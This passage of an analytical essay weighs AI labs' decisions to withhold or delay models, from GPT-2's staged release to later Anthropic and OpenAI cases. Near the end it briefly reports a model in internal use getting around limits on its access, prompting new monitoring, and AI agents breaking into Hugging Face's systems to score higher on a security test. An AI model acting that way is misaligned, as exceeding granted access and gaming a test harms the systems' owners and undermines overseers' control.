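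The extra replications also could not have made the model available sooner than full publication in February would have. A backlash could have shortened the delay only compared with a quieter kind of caution, in which OpenAI withheld the model without drawing attention to its dangers.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard, a founder of fast.ai, argued that attention matters because the hard part of developing a technology is usually showing that something can be done, after which others can solve the engineering problems. Once OpenAI had published its samples, every competent group knew that a larger model trained on more text would write that well. Most of the backlash therefore came from the publicity, which OpenAI wanted for the sake of the norm.

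Some groups replicated the model and published it, while others, such as Hugging Face and AI21 Labs, held back. A company that has to work with OpenAI's researchers has something to lose by offending them, while a student can become known by doing what a famous laboratory says people should not do. But a few defiant groups can outweigh many cooperative ones, because one public copy is enough to make the model widely available.

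A lasting backlash would be more serious than a few extra copies of GPT-2. Leahy learned how to train large language models partly because OpenAI had withheld one, and he went on to help found a group that published them. He might have done so anyway. In 2024, Clark warned of a political backlash to proposals for strict AI regulation, writing that people who want to protect the future also "create and equip an army from the present" to oppose them. GPT-2 offers little evidence of a political effect that large, because the researchers who objected to its release strategy were mostly defending scientific openness, which they already believed in.

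### What outside researchers lost

Within weeks of the announcement, EFF made the most thorough case that OpenAI's caution was harming research. OpenAI had given a few journalists advance access to the full model, while most researchers could not use it. The press then published headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse", and the people best able to judge such claims had no way to check them. If OpenAI could let journalists try the model without losing control of it, it could have done the same for academics.

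EFF also argued that withholding GPT-2 put independent researchers at a disadvantage to powerful organizations, which could build their own copies. OpenAI had listed general risks without rigorously assessing them, so researchers needed the model to find out which risks were real and how to reduce them. EFF expected that the longer outsiders had to wait, the more copies powerful organizations would build and the less the public would understand about them. It therefore thought this delay, unlike a delay in publishing a software flaw, would make the risk worse.

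Howard estimated that training a copy would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily afford that, but a small research group or a local newspaper could not. Howard thought the best defense against machine-written propaganda was a large community using the same tools to identify it and push back, as volunteers do on Wikipedia. People who never get to use a model also have to judge it by press reports.

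The Grover team's objection came from experience. Its members wanted to study how to detect false news written by a language model, which required producing it as an attacker would, with control over the headline, topic and supposed source. OpenAI offered them only restricted access to GPT-2, so they built their own model. The restriction therefore led to duplicated work and a second model that someone could misuse.

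Not all of these critics were sure that OpenAI should have published. Howard wrote, "Frankly, I don't know," about whether to release the model. Howard did not want to promote a norm that researchers could release a dangerous tool without warning, and saw some value in a couple of months of "breathing room."

Starting in May, OpenAI addressed some of the objections by publishing samples and offering access to research partners, though these included far fewer academics than EFF had wanted. The staged release mostly held up outside research that needed the weights of the larger models, for nine months at most.

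This loss was modest, but the precaution that caused it prevented little harm, and the people affected might have shown sooner that the danger was small. OpenAI could also have remedied it at little expense. A hosted demonstration for a few hundred academics in February would have kept the weights secret and let critics test OpenAI's claims while people were still arguing about them.

### A drill presented as an emergency

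If OpenAI withheld GPT-2 mainly to set a norm but told the public it was preventing harm, it misled people, even if the norm was good. It would have used their fear for a purpose they did not know about. This objection differs from the complaint that OpenAI overestimated the danger, which would have been an honest mistake.

Fire drills illustrate the issue. When a company announces a drill, employees practice leaving the building without believing there is a fire. An unannounced drill gives them more realistic practice, but for a few minutes they are frightened of a fire that does not exist. Most people accept this because the company tells them the truth straight afterwards and they are the ones who benefit from the practice. A drill that the company never explained would be harder to defend. Employees who later worked out that the alarm had been a drill might reasonably stay at their desks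 the next time they heard one.

OpenAI's case lies somewhere between these. Its staff seem to have been really unsure about the danger, and they presented their caution both as a safeguard against possible harm and as practice that would be useful even if there was no danger. Anyone who read the whole announcement could find both purposes in it, which answers the charge of outright deception.

It does not fully answer the charge of giving a misleading impression. OpenAI described the danger first and concretely, and expressed its uncertainty further down in general terms. It also said it was unsure whether its decision was right, but not how likely it thought misuse was. "We think this model is probably harmless, but we want to practice withholding one" would have been a very different announcement. Some staff recalled the decision as partly symbolic, which suggests that at least some of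 them could have endorsed that statement. LeClerc and Joslyn's result suggests that stating a probability might even have made people more willing to heed the next warning.

Few journalists would have reported a frank statement from OpenAI that the danger was probably small. Because OpenAI needed attention to establish a norm, it had an incentive to let the danger sound large, whether or not anyone consciously acted on it. Anthropic was more open in 2025, when it gave practice as one reason for Claude Opus 4's stronger safeguards. But Anthropic was releasing a product and did not need a warning to make the news.

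How people judge a false alarm seems to depend on why it happened. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define "false alarm", the most common answer described a reasonable warning about something that then did not occur. Another 35 percent described a warning without good cause, and some of them mentioned false information or lies. If a developer explains its doubts in advance, people are more likely to attribute its failed warning to bad luck.

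### How the uncertainty disappeared

Little of OpenAI's doubt reached the public. The Week's *What makes OpenAI’s text robot ‘malicious’?* said fears over the breakthrough were "so great" that the company was departing from its normal practice. Some coverage was more balanced. MIT Technology Review quoted Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, who was not very worried and said, "You don't need AI to create fake news".

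Over time, people reduced the story to the phrase "too dangerous to release", which OpenAI had not used in its announcement. Naoki Shibuya (2022), in *GPT-2: Too Dangerous To Release (2019)*, wrote that OpenAI had deemed the model too dangerous, but in the passage Shibuya quoted as support, OpenAI mentioned only "concerns" and called its approach an experiment. In 2026, both Marcus and The Decoder attributed the phrase to OpenAI. People who cite GPT-2 as a false alarm are therefore often citing a more confident warning than OpenAI gave.

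Careless reporting only partly explains the headlines, because the approach OpenAI chose also made them likely. Withholding a model was so unusual in 2019 that people took the decision itself as a sign of how worried OpenAI was, whatever the company wrote about its doubts. OpenAI could have foreseen this, especially as it had briefed journalists early and wanted them to cover the risks.

Letting people use the model could be more persuasive than a warning. In February, The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big, bad text generator?* called a sample of GPT-2's writing "Impressive, not terrifying". Nobody did any notable harm with GPT-2 between then and August, when the same reporter tried the third GPT-2 model, which was now public, and wrote that "this release is different". The Next Web's headline called it the scariest thing the reporter had ever seen.

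### Why a warning is also an advertisement

According to Howard, academics commonly believed that OpenAI had no reason to withhold GPT-2 except to generate "media hype". Clark recalls that some people saw the release as "weird marketing for a trinket".

OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, but publicity could help it raise money, so a reader in 2019 had good reason to wonder whether its caution was partly meant to attract attention. In March of that year it set up a company that could take money from investors, and in July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. Nothing in the record connects the release strategy to either event, and a laboratory that wanted only to impress investors could have published GPT-2's story about unicorns without a list of misuses.

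A developer cannot easily avoid this suspicion, because only a capable model can be dangerous. Anyone who warns that a language model could deceive newspaper readers is also saying that it writes like a journalist. Shibuya wrote that OpenAI's statement made the public wonder how powerful GPT-2 must be. Serazio (2026) makes the same point about warnings of human extinction in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Serazio, who studies media and culture, thinks a warning can be sincere and still help to sell the product, "intentional or not".

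In April 2026, a column from the law firm Paul, Weiss responded to Mythos by arguing that the existence of a model too powerful for public release was "itself a sufficient reason" to stop calling AI hype. By that reasoning, a company can show its technology is powerful simply by declining to release it.

Honest and cynical warnings both attract publicity, so publicity is poor evidence of a company's motive. Better evidence is whether the company does things a publicist would advise against, such as letting outsiders test its claims, publishing results that make the model look weak, or warning about dangers that are embarrassing rather than impressive. OpenAI did some of this in 2019, when it listed GPT-2's typical failures and later reported how little misuse it had found. But in February of that year, when the headlines appeared, hardly anyone outside the company could test the full model.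 The programmer Simon Willison, quoted in The Decoder, granted in 2026 that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he still expected Anthropic's caution to be justified. Maintainers of widely used software were by then reporting a sudden change in what AI could find in their code.

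## Where the three standards disagree

Someone can accept that withholding GPT-2 prevented little harm and had real costs, and still think OpenAI was right because of the norm it proposed or the practice it gained. A critic can answer that norms and preparation matter only if they reduce harm, or that a defender could use them to excuse any decision.

### One standard or three

Nobody would want a norm against releasing dangerous models if such models did no damage, and practice in handling a risky release is useful mainly because a badly handled one could hurt people. We can therefore treat both as harm prevention over a longer period, and write the benefit of a cautious decision as one sum:

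*Harm prevented = harm from this model + harm from other developers' later models + harm from the developer's own later models*

Norms mostly affect the second term and preparation the third. A single sum is useful because people have to compare amounts, so a norm that would prevent very little harm cannot outweigh a large loss just because it has its own heading.

The sum also avoids counting the same benefit twice. Suppose a company withholds a model in 2026 that would have done $10 million of harm. It does so only because its managers expect rivals to do the same and its staff know from 2019 how to run a restricted release. If either reason had been missing, it would have published the model. Someone judging the 2019 release by norms would credit it with $10 million, and so would someone judging it by preparation. Adding the two gives $20 million, twice the actual harm prevented. Such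 double counting could easily happen with GPT-2, because people such as Clark and Dario Amodei took both their views on caution and their experience of it to Anthropic.

The argument is a good explanation of why most people care about norms and preparation, but the sum is hard to use because each term needs different evidence. To estimate the harm from GPT-2 itself, we need the dates of replications and records of misuse. For norms, we need to know why other developers acted as they did, and for preparation, whether OpenAI's staff used their procedures again. Good evidence about one term may not help with the others. For example, a spammer could have asked the Grover team for its model by email, but knowing this doesn't help us work out whether Google's managers were thinking of GPT-2 when they withheld Meena.

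The three standards can also be judged at different times. Harm prevented could be judged by September 2019, when other groups had published similar models and the delay was therefore over. The verdict on norms has kept changing. In the summer of 2019, an observer could have pointed to Hugging Face, AI21 Labs and the Grover team as followers. After Meta gave up on restricting LLaMA in 2023, the same observer might have concluded that the norm no longer held. In 2026, The Decoder judged that the industry had abandoned GPT-2's precedent and instead released models after adding safeguards, until Anthropic restricted Mythos. Preparation can be tested only when the developer next has a risky model. For OpenAI, that took seven months with GPT-3, and more than six years for a release whose safety depended on its safeguards.

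A developer also needs to know which aim it is pursuing, because each calls for a different plan. If it wants to limit harm from one model, it should probably say little about what the model can do. If it wants to set a norm, it has to publicize its restraint. If it wants to prepare its own organization, it can rehearse in private, but the rehearsal has to include some unexpected problems.

Some people would object that results are the wrong measure, because care under uncertainty is a professional duty. A nurse who skips the sponge count before a surgical wound is closed has done wrong even if no sponge was left inside. On this view, OpenAI could have been right to hold GPT-2 back in February 2019 even if that prevented no harm, influenced no other laboratory and taught its staff nothing. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, relied on a related idea in 2026 when he argued that an AI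 company should be liable if its lack of "reasonable care" leads to damage (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

Someone who cares only about harm can reply that professions adopt such duties because those duties prevent harm on average. That is probably why surgical teams count sponges, but we still judge a nurse by whether they did the count.

It is harder to say what the duty required of OpenAI, because there was no agreed standard of reasonable care for language models. OpenAI had cited other fields' debates about cases with "clear misuse potential", but GPT-2's potential for misuse was not clear. A duty of care also includes finding out how large the danger is. OpenAI did well by this measure when it waited, but less well on research, having done little by April 2019 on the dangers it had named.

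### Saying in advance what failure would look like

A standard can't be used to judge OpenAI's caution if every outcome satisfies it, and a determined defender can always name a precedent or a lesson. If other laboratories withhold their models, the defender can say that OpenAI set an example, and if they publish, that it at least started a debate. If OpenAI's staff made mistakes, the defender can say that they learned from them.

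Judging by harm has the same problem, because a developer that withholds a model can claim that its caution worked if nobody misuses the model, or that it was right to worry if somebody misuses a similar one.

Anyone who judges release caution by the norms it set or the preparation it prompted should state what would count as failure. An attempt to set a norm fails if developers with comparably risky models release them without considering misuse, or if cautious developers abandon caution as soon as it loses them money. It does damage if researchers publish in order to defy it. Preparation fails if the developer does not use its procedures on its next risky model, or if it repeats a mistake it has already written down. A lesson should count only if someone can point to a later decision that it changed.

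OpenAI's record after GPT-2 shows that a developer can fail these tests. OpenAI passed one by reusing gradual access and monitoring for GPT-3, but did poorly on another because it filtered GPT-3's training text less strictly than it might have, despite its own researchers' warning about bias.

A defender could still choose the test after seeing the results. To prevent this, a developer can write down beforehand which norm it wants, who should follow it, what skill its staff will practice and when it will review the outcome. The table compares an invented plan of this kind for GPT-2 with what OpenAI wrote in 2019.

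| Item | What a plan could have said in February 2019 | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Assess misuse, and publish the assessment, before releasing a text generator | The AI community will need to address publication norms thoughtfully |
| Who should follow it | Every laboratory able to train a model of GPT-2's size | "The AI community" |
| Skill to practice | Deciding within two weeks whether a report of misuse should stop the next release | Nothing in February; in May, staged release and sharing with partners |
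| Date of review | 14 August 2019 | "In six months" |
| Sign of failure | Most of these laboratories release models without an assessment | None |

OpenAI was precise only about the date of its review, which it published on 20 August, six days after the six months were up. In May it had said the review would include a fuller analysis of the social effects of language models and its "heuristics for release decisions". It delivered the analysis, but the heuristics were less developed. In May OpenAI had listed the factors it considered, but in November Solaiman and colleagues were still asking for a framework for weighing them.

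In August, OpenAI openly reported some unwelcome results, including the number of groups that had replicated GPT-2 and the weakness of detectors. On norms, it mostly listed signs of support, writing that Hugging Face and the Grover team had "explicitly adopted similar staged release approaches" and that DeepMind had discussed the importance of publication norms. Because OpenAI had never said how many laboratories would have to follow its example, or by when, no such list could have shown that the experiment had failed.

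Whether OpenAI had set a norm would have depended on the norm's exact wording. If OpenAI had written in February that laboratories should assess misuse before publishing, it could have named Salesforce as a follower by September. If it had written that laboratories should hold back when unsure, both Salesforce and the Brown students would have counted against it. Without a written aim, OpenAI's supporters could correctly claim success under the first version, and its critics could correctly claim failure under the second.

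It also matters who does the review. In 2019, OpenAI's own policy team examined the effects of the decision, MIT Technology Review reported. In 2026, Amodei acknowledged a similar weakness in Anthropic's risk reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, treats this as an admission that a long report can still be incomplete. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who helped found a nonprofit on AI standards, wants companies to commit in advance to how fast they develop AI. He told Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

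### Four later cases

Anthropic withheld its first chatbot in 2022 and restricted Mythos in 2026. Both decisions concerned release, as did OpenAI's decision about GPT-2. Also in 2026, OpenAI stopped its own staff from using a new model, and Anthropic delayed training one. These two decisions concerned internal use and training, so they are not strictly release caution, but people defend them with the same arguments.

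| Case | What the company restricted | Harm prevented | Norms | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2022 | Release | Little: OpenAI launched ChatGPT within the year | Weak: a competitor released first, and Anthropic then joined the race | Unclear: Anthropic learned what holding back alone costs, but may have learned little about safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Release | Probably substantial: defenders could fix flaws first | Undecided: it depends on what rivals do with similar models | Good: Anthropic planned to test safeguards on a less risky model |
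| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Internal use | Good: the pause stopped behavior that staff had seen | Weak: OpenAI did not ask other companies to do the same | Very good: OpenAI turned failures into new tests before restoring access |
| Anthropic's next model, 2026 | Training | Very little from the delay itself; unknown from better security | Undecided: Anthropic wants others to follow | Promising: Anthropic is practicing a slowdown with strong models |

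### Claude in 2022 and Mythos in 2026

Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In an interview quoted by NDTV, Amodei said the company did not release it for fear of starting "an arms race" that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. The danger he described came more from how competitors would react than from how people might use Claude. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and by Amodei's account the race then began. Anthropic had delayed it by less than a year, if at all, because competitors can also speed up when they hear how good an unreleased model is.

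Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). If he is right, the decision is much better evidence of commitment than OpenAI's restraint with GPT-2, which cost OpenAI little. But nobody outside Anthropic has measured the loss, and Amodei was describing it more than three years later.

The decision did little to establish a norm of holding back. *Prisoner's dilemma* (2024) reports that Amodei compared the decision to the game of that name, in which two prisoners would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason to betray the other. Anthropic had held back and a competitor had not, which is the worst outcome for a company that cares only about its own interests. A company watching this would learn not to expect others to wait.

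Anthropic may have learned the same thing. It later argued that a pause in AI development would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. But that lesson would be about competition and would not have made Anthropic better at safeguarding a model.

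Anthropic had a clearer purpose in delaying Mythos. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it was concerned that attackers would use such models against the software that runs banks, hospitals and power supplies, and it wanted developers to fix flaws first. For example, Mythos found a series of bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, that let it take control of a machine. Developers have since patched them.

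Under the terms The Decoder describes, partners could use Mythos only to defend software. The eleven partners named at the start included Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations got access to check important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also planned a program through which security professionals could apply for exemptions from its restrictions. OpenAI had given four research partners access to GPT-2 to find out whether it was dangerous, whereas Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos to reduce a danger it had already demonstrated.

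The restriction lasted only about two months. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was releasing Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, and a version called Mythos 5 to vetted partners. To estimate the harm prevented, one would want to know how many serious flaws developers had fixed in that time, and how soon attackers could have used an equally capable model from someone else. Just over a week before the release, Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public, so a skeptic could suspect that it ended the restriction for business reasons. A published list of the repairs required before release would have answered that suspicion.

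The Decoder compared the case with GPT-2 and wrote that this time there was "real evidence on the table". It also proposed a test. OpenAI had reportedly finished the first stage of training a model code-named Spud, and if Spud turned out to be similarly good at hacking, OpenAI's release strategy would show whether Anthropic's restraint had become a norm or was an exception. Unlike OpenAI's 2019 announcement, the test involves a specific company and a rough date, but it came from a news site rather than from Anthropic. The Chinese company Moonshot has since provided mixed evidence by reducing the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro and then publishing the weights.

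Anthropic's plan to refine its safeguards on a less risky Claude model first was also a way to practice for riskier models. It had done something similar in 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards before it was sure a model needed them.

### OpenAI's pause of internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work on a problem by itself for very long periods. OpenAI had let some of its staff use the model under monitoring. The model did things they did not want, including getting around limits on what it could access, and OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed this behavior. OpenAI stopped internal use, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to keep track of instructions for longer, and added a monitor that watches a whole series of actions and can interrupt it. It then let a limited group use the model again.

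The harm-prevention standard is easier to apply here than to GPT-2. OpenAI was responding to behavior it had observed, so it did not have to guess whether the danger was real. Replication also matters less, because a competitor that builds a similar long-running model does not bring back the risk on OpenAI's computers. A company can protect itself from its own model without anyone else's cooperation, much as the biologists at Asilomar could make their own laboratories safer.

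The pause prepared OpenAI in ways the GPT-2 release never had, and what OpenAI learned changed a later decision. Staff practiced withdrawing a model from its users, though these were colleagues and not paying customers. They also checked what they had learned by rerunning a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is weaker evidence than an independent test would provide, because OpenAI chose the tasks and graded the results, and a model does not behave exactly the same way each time.

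Another incident that summer makes this verdict less certain. AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The breach counts against the lessons only if it happened after OpenAI had installed its new monitoring, which would mean they had not spread far enough within the company.

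OpenAI published its account hoping other developers would prepare for similar problems. The account could help them do so, but the case has little to do with norms because OpenAI did not ask them to promise anything.

### Anthropic's training delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights against theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies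 are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay achieves very little if measured by time alone. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but notes that Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Even three days is less than 1 percent of the "extra year or two" that Amodei, in his September essay, hoped a slower pace might gain.

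Anthropic is also trying a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout a period of rapid AI progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

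In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, Amodei is offering to slow to 85, when the only safe thing is to stop.

These estimates cover only part of the harm calculation. Anthropic's main stated reason for the training delay was to improve its defenses. If its staff use the six weeks to fix a security gap that could have let someone steal the model weights, they might prevent great harm even if the delay doesn't postpone dangerous capabilities. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to work such as alignment and security. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet say how much safer this has made the company.

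In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) is more explicit than OpenAI was in 2019 about how other companies are supposed to follow. He says Anthropic's steps demonstrate its belief in principles that he wants to see in law. He also describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces push the rest to copy it. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of such a practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it.

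This might change behavior without creating a norm. A company that copies a practice to attract staff does not have to believe that anyone ought to follow it, and it may stop when candidates lose interest or the practice becomes too expensive. Mowshowitz warns that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the companies they turned down. He also thinks Anthropic's own standards are "woefully inadequate". If he is right, the public would not be safe even if other companies copied those standards perfectly.

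Outsiders also cannot tell how much Anthropic is giving up without knowing what it had planned for those six weeks. Its shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement, Nolan reports, so investors do not seem to have expected a large loss. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another reader replied that moving many researchers to safety work is a real sacrifice.

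The case for the delay as preparation is stronger. Lifland values the 14-day wait partly because Anthropic will be "practicing this pacing technique". In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development. In a comment published with their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Jasjeet Sekhon wrote that people must build such tools "before we need them". A company that has never postponed a training run may not know which teams a delay would leave idle, or who has the authority to extend it. It can find out in six weeks, even if the delay affects no one else.

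Practicing with today's models also avoids a weakness of practicing with GPT-2. OpenAI could learn from releasing GPT-2 how to make a decision, but hardly anything about how a dangerous model behaves. According to Ball, Amodei wrote in September that studying the alignment of 2023's models had felt like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria, and GPT-2 was far weaker than those models.

Anthropic has set a date for reviewing the delay, as OpenAI did in 2019, but it has also named a condition for extending it. Amodei said he could do so "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He did not say how much progress would be enough, so Anthropic can declare itself satisfied with almost any result. It has begun to work with outside evaluators who are supposed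 to have roughly the same access as its employees. If they report in January on what Anthropic improved and what it left undone, the public will have a more independent account of this delay than OpenAI gave of its own in August 2019.
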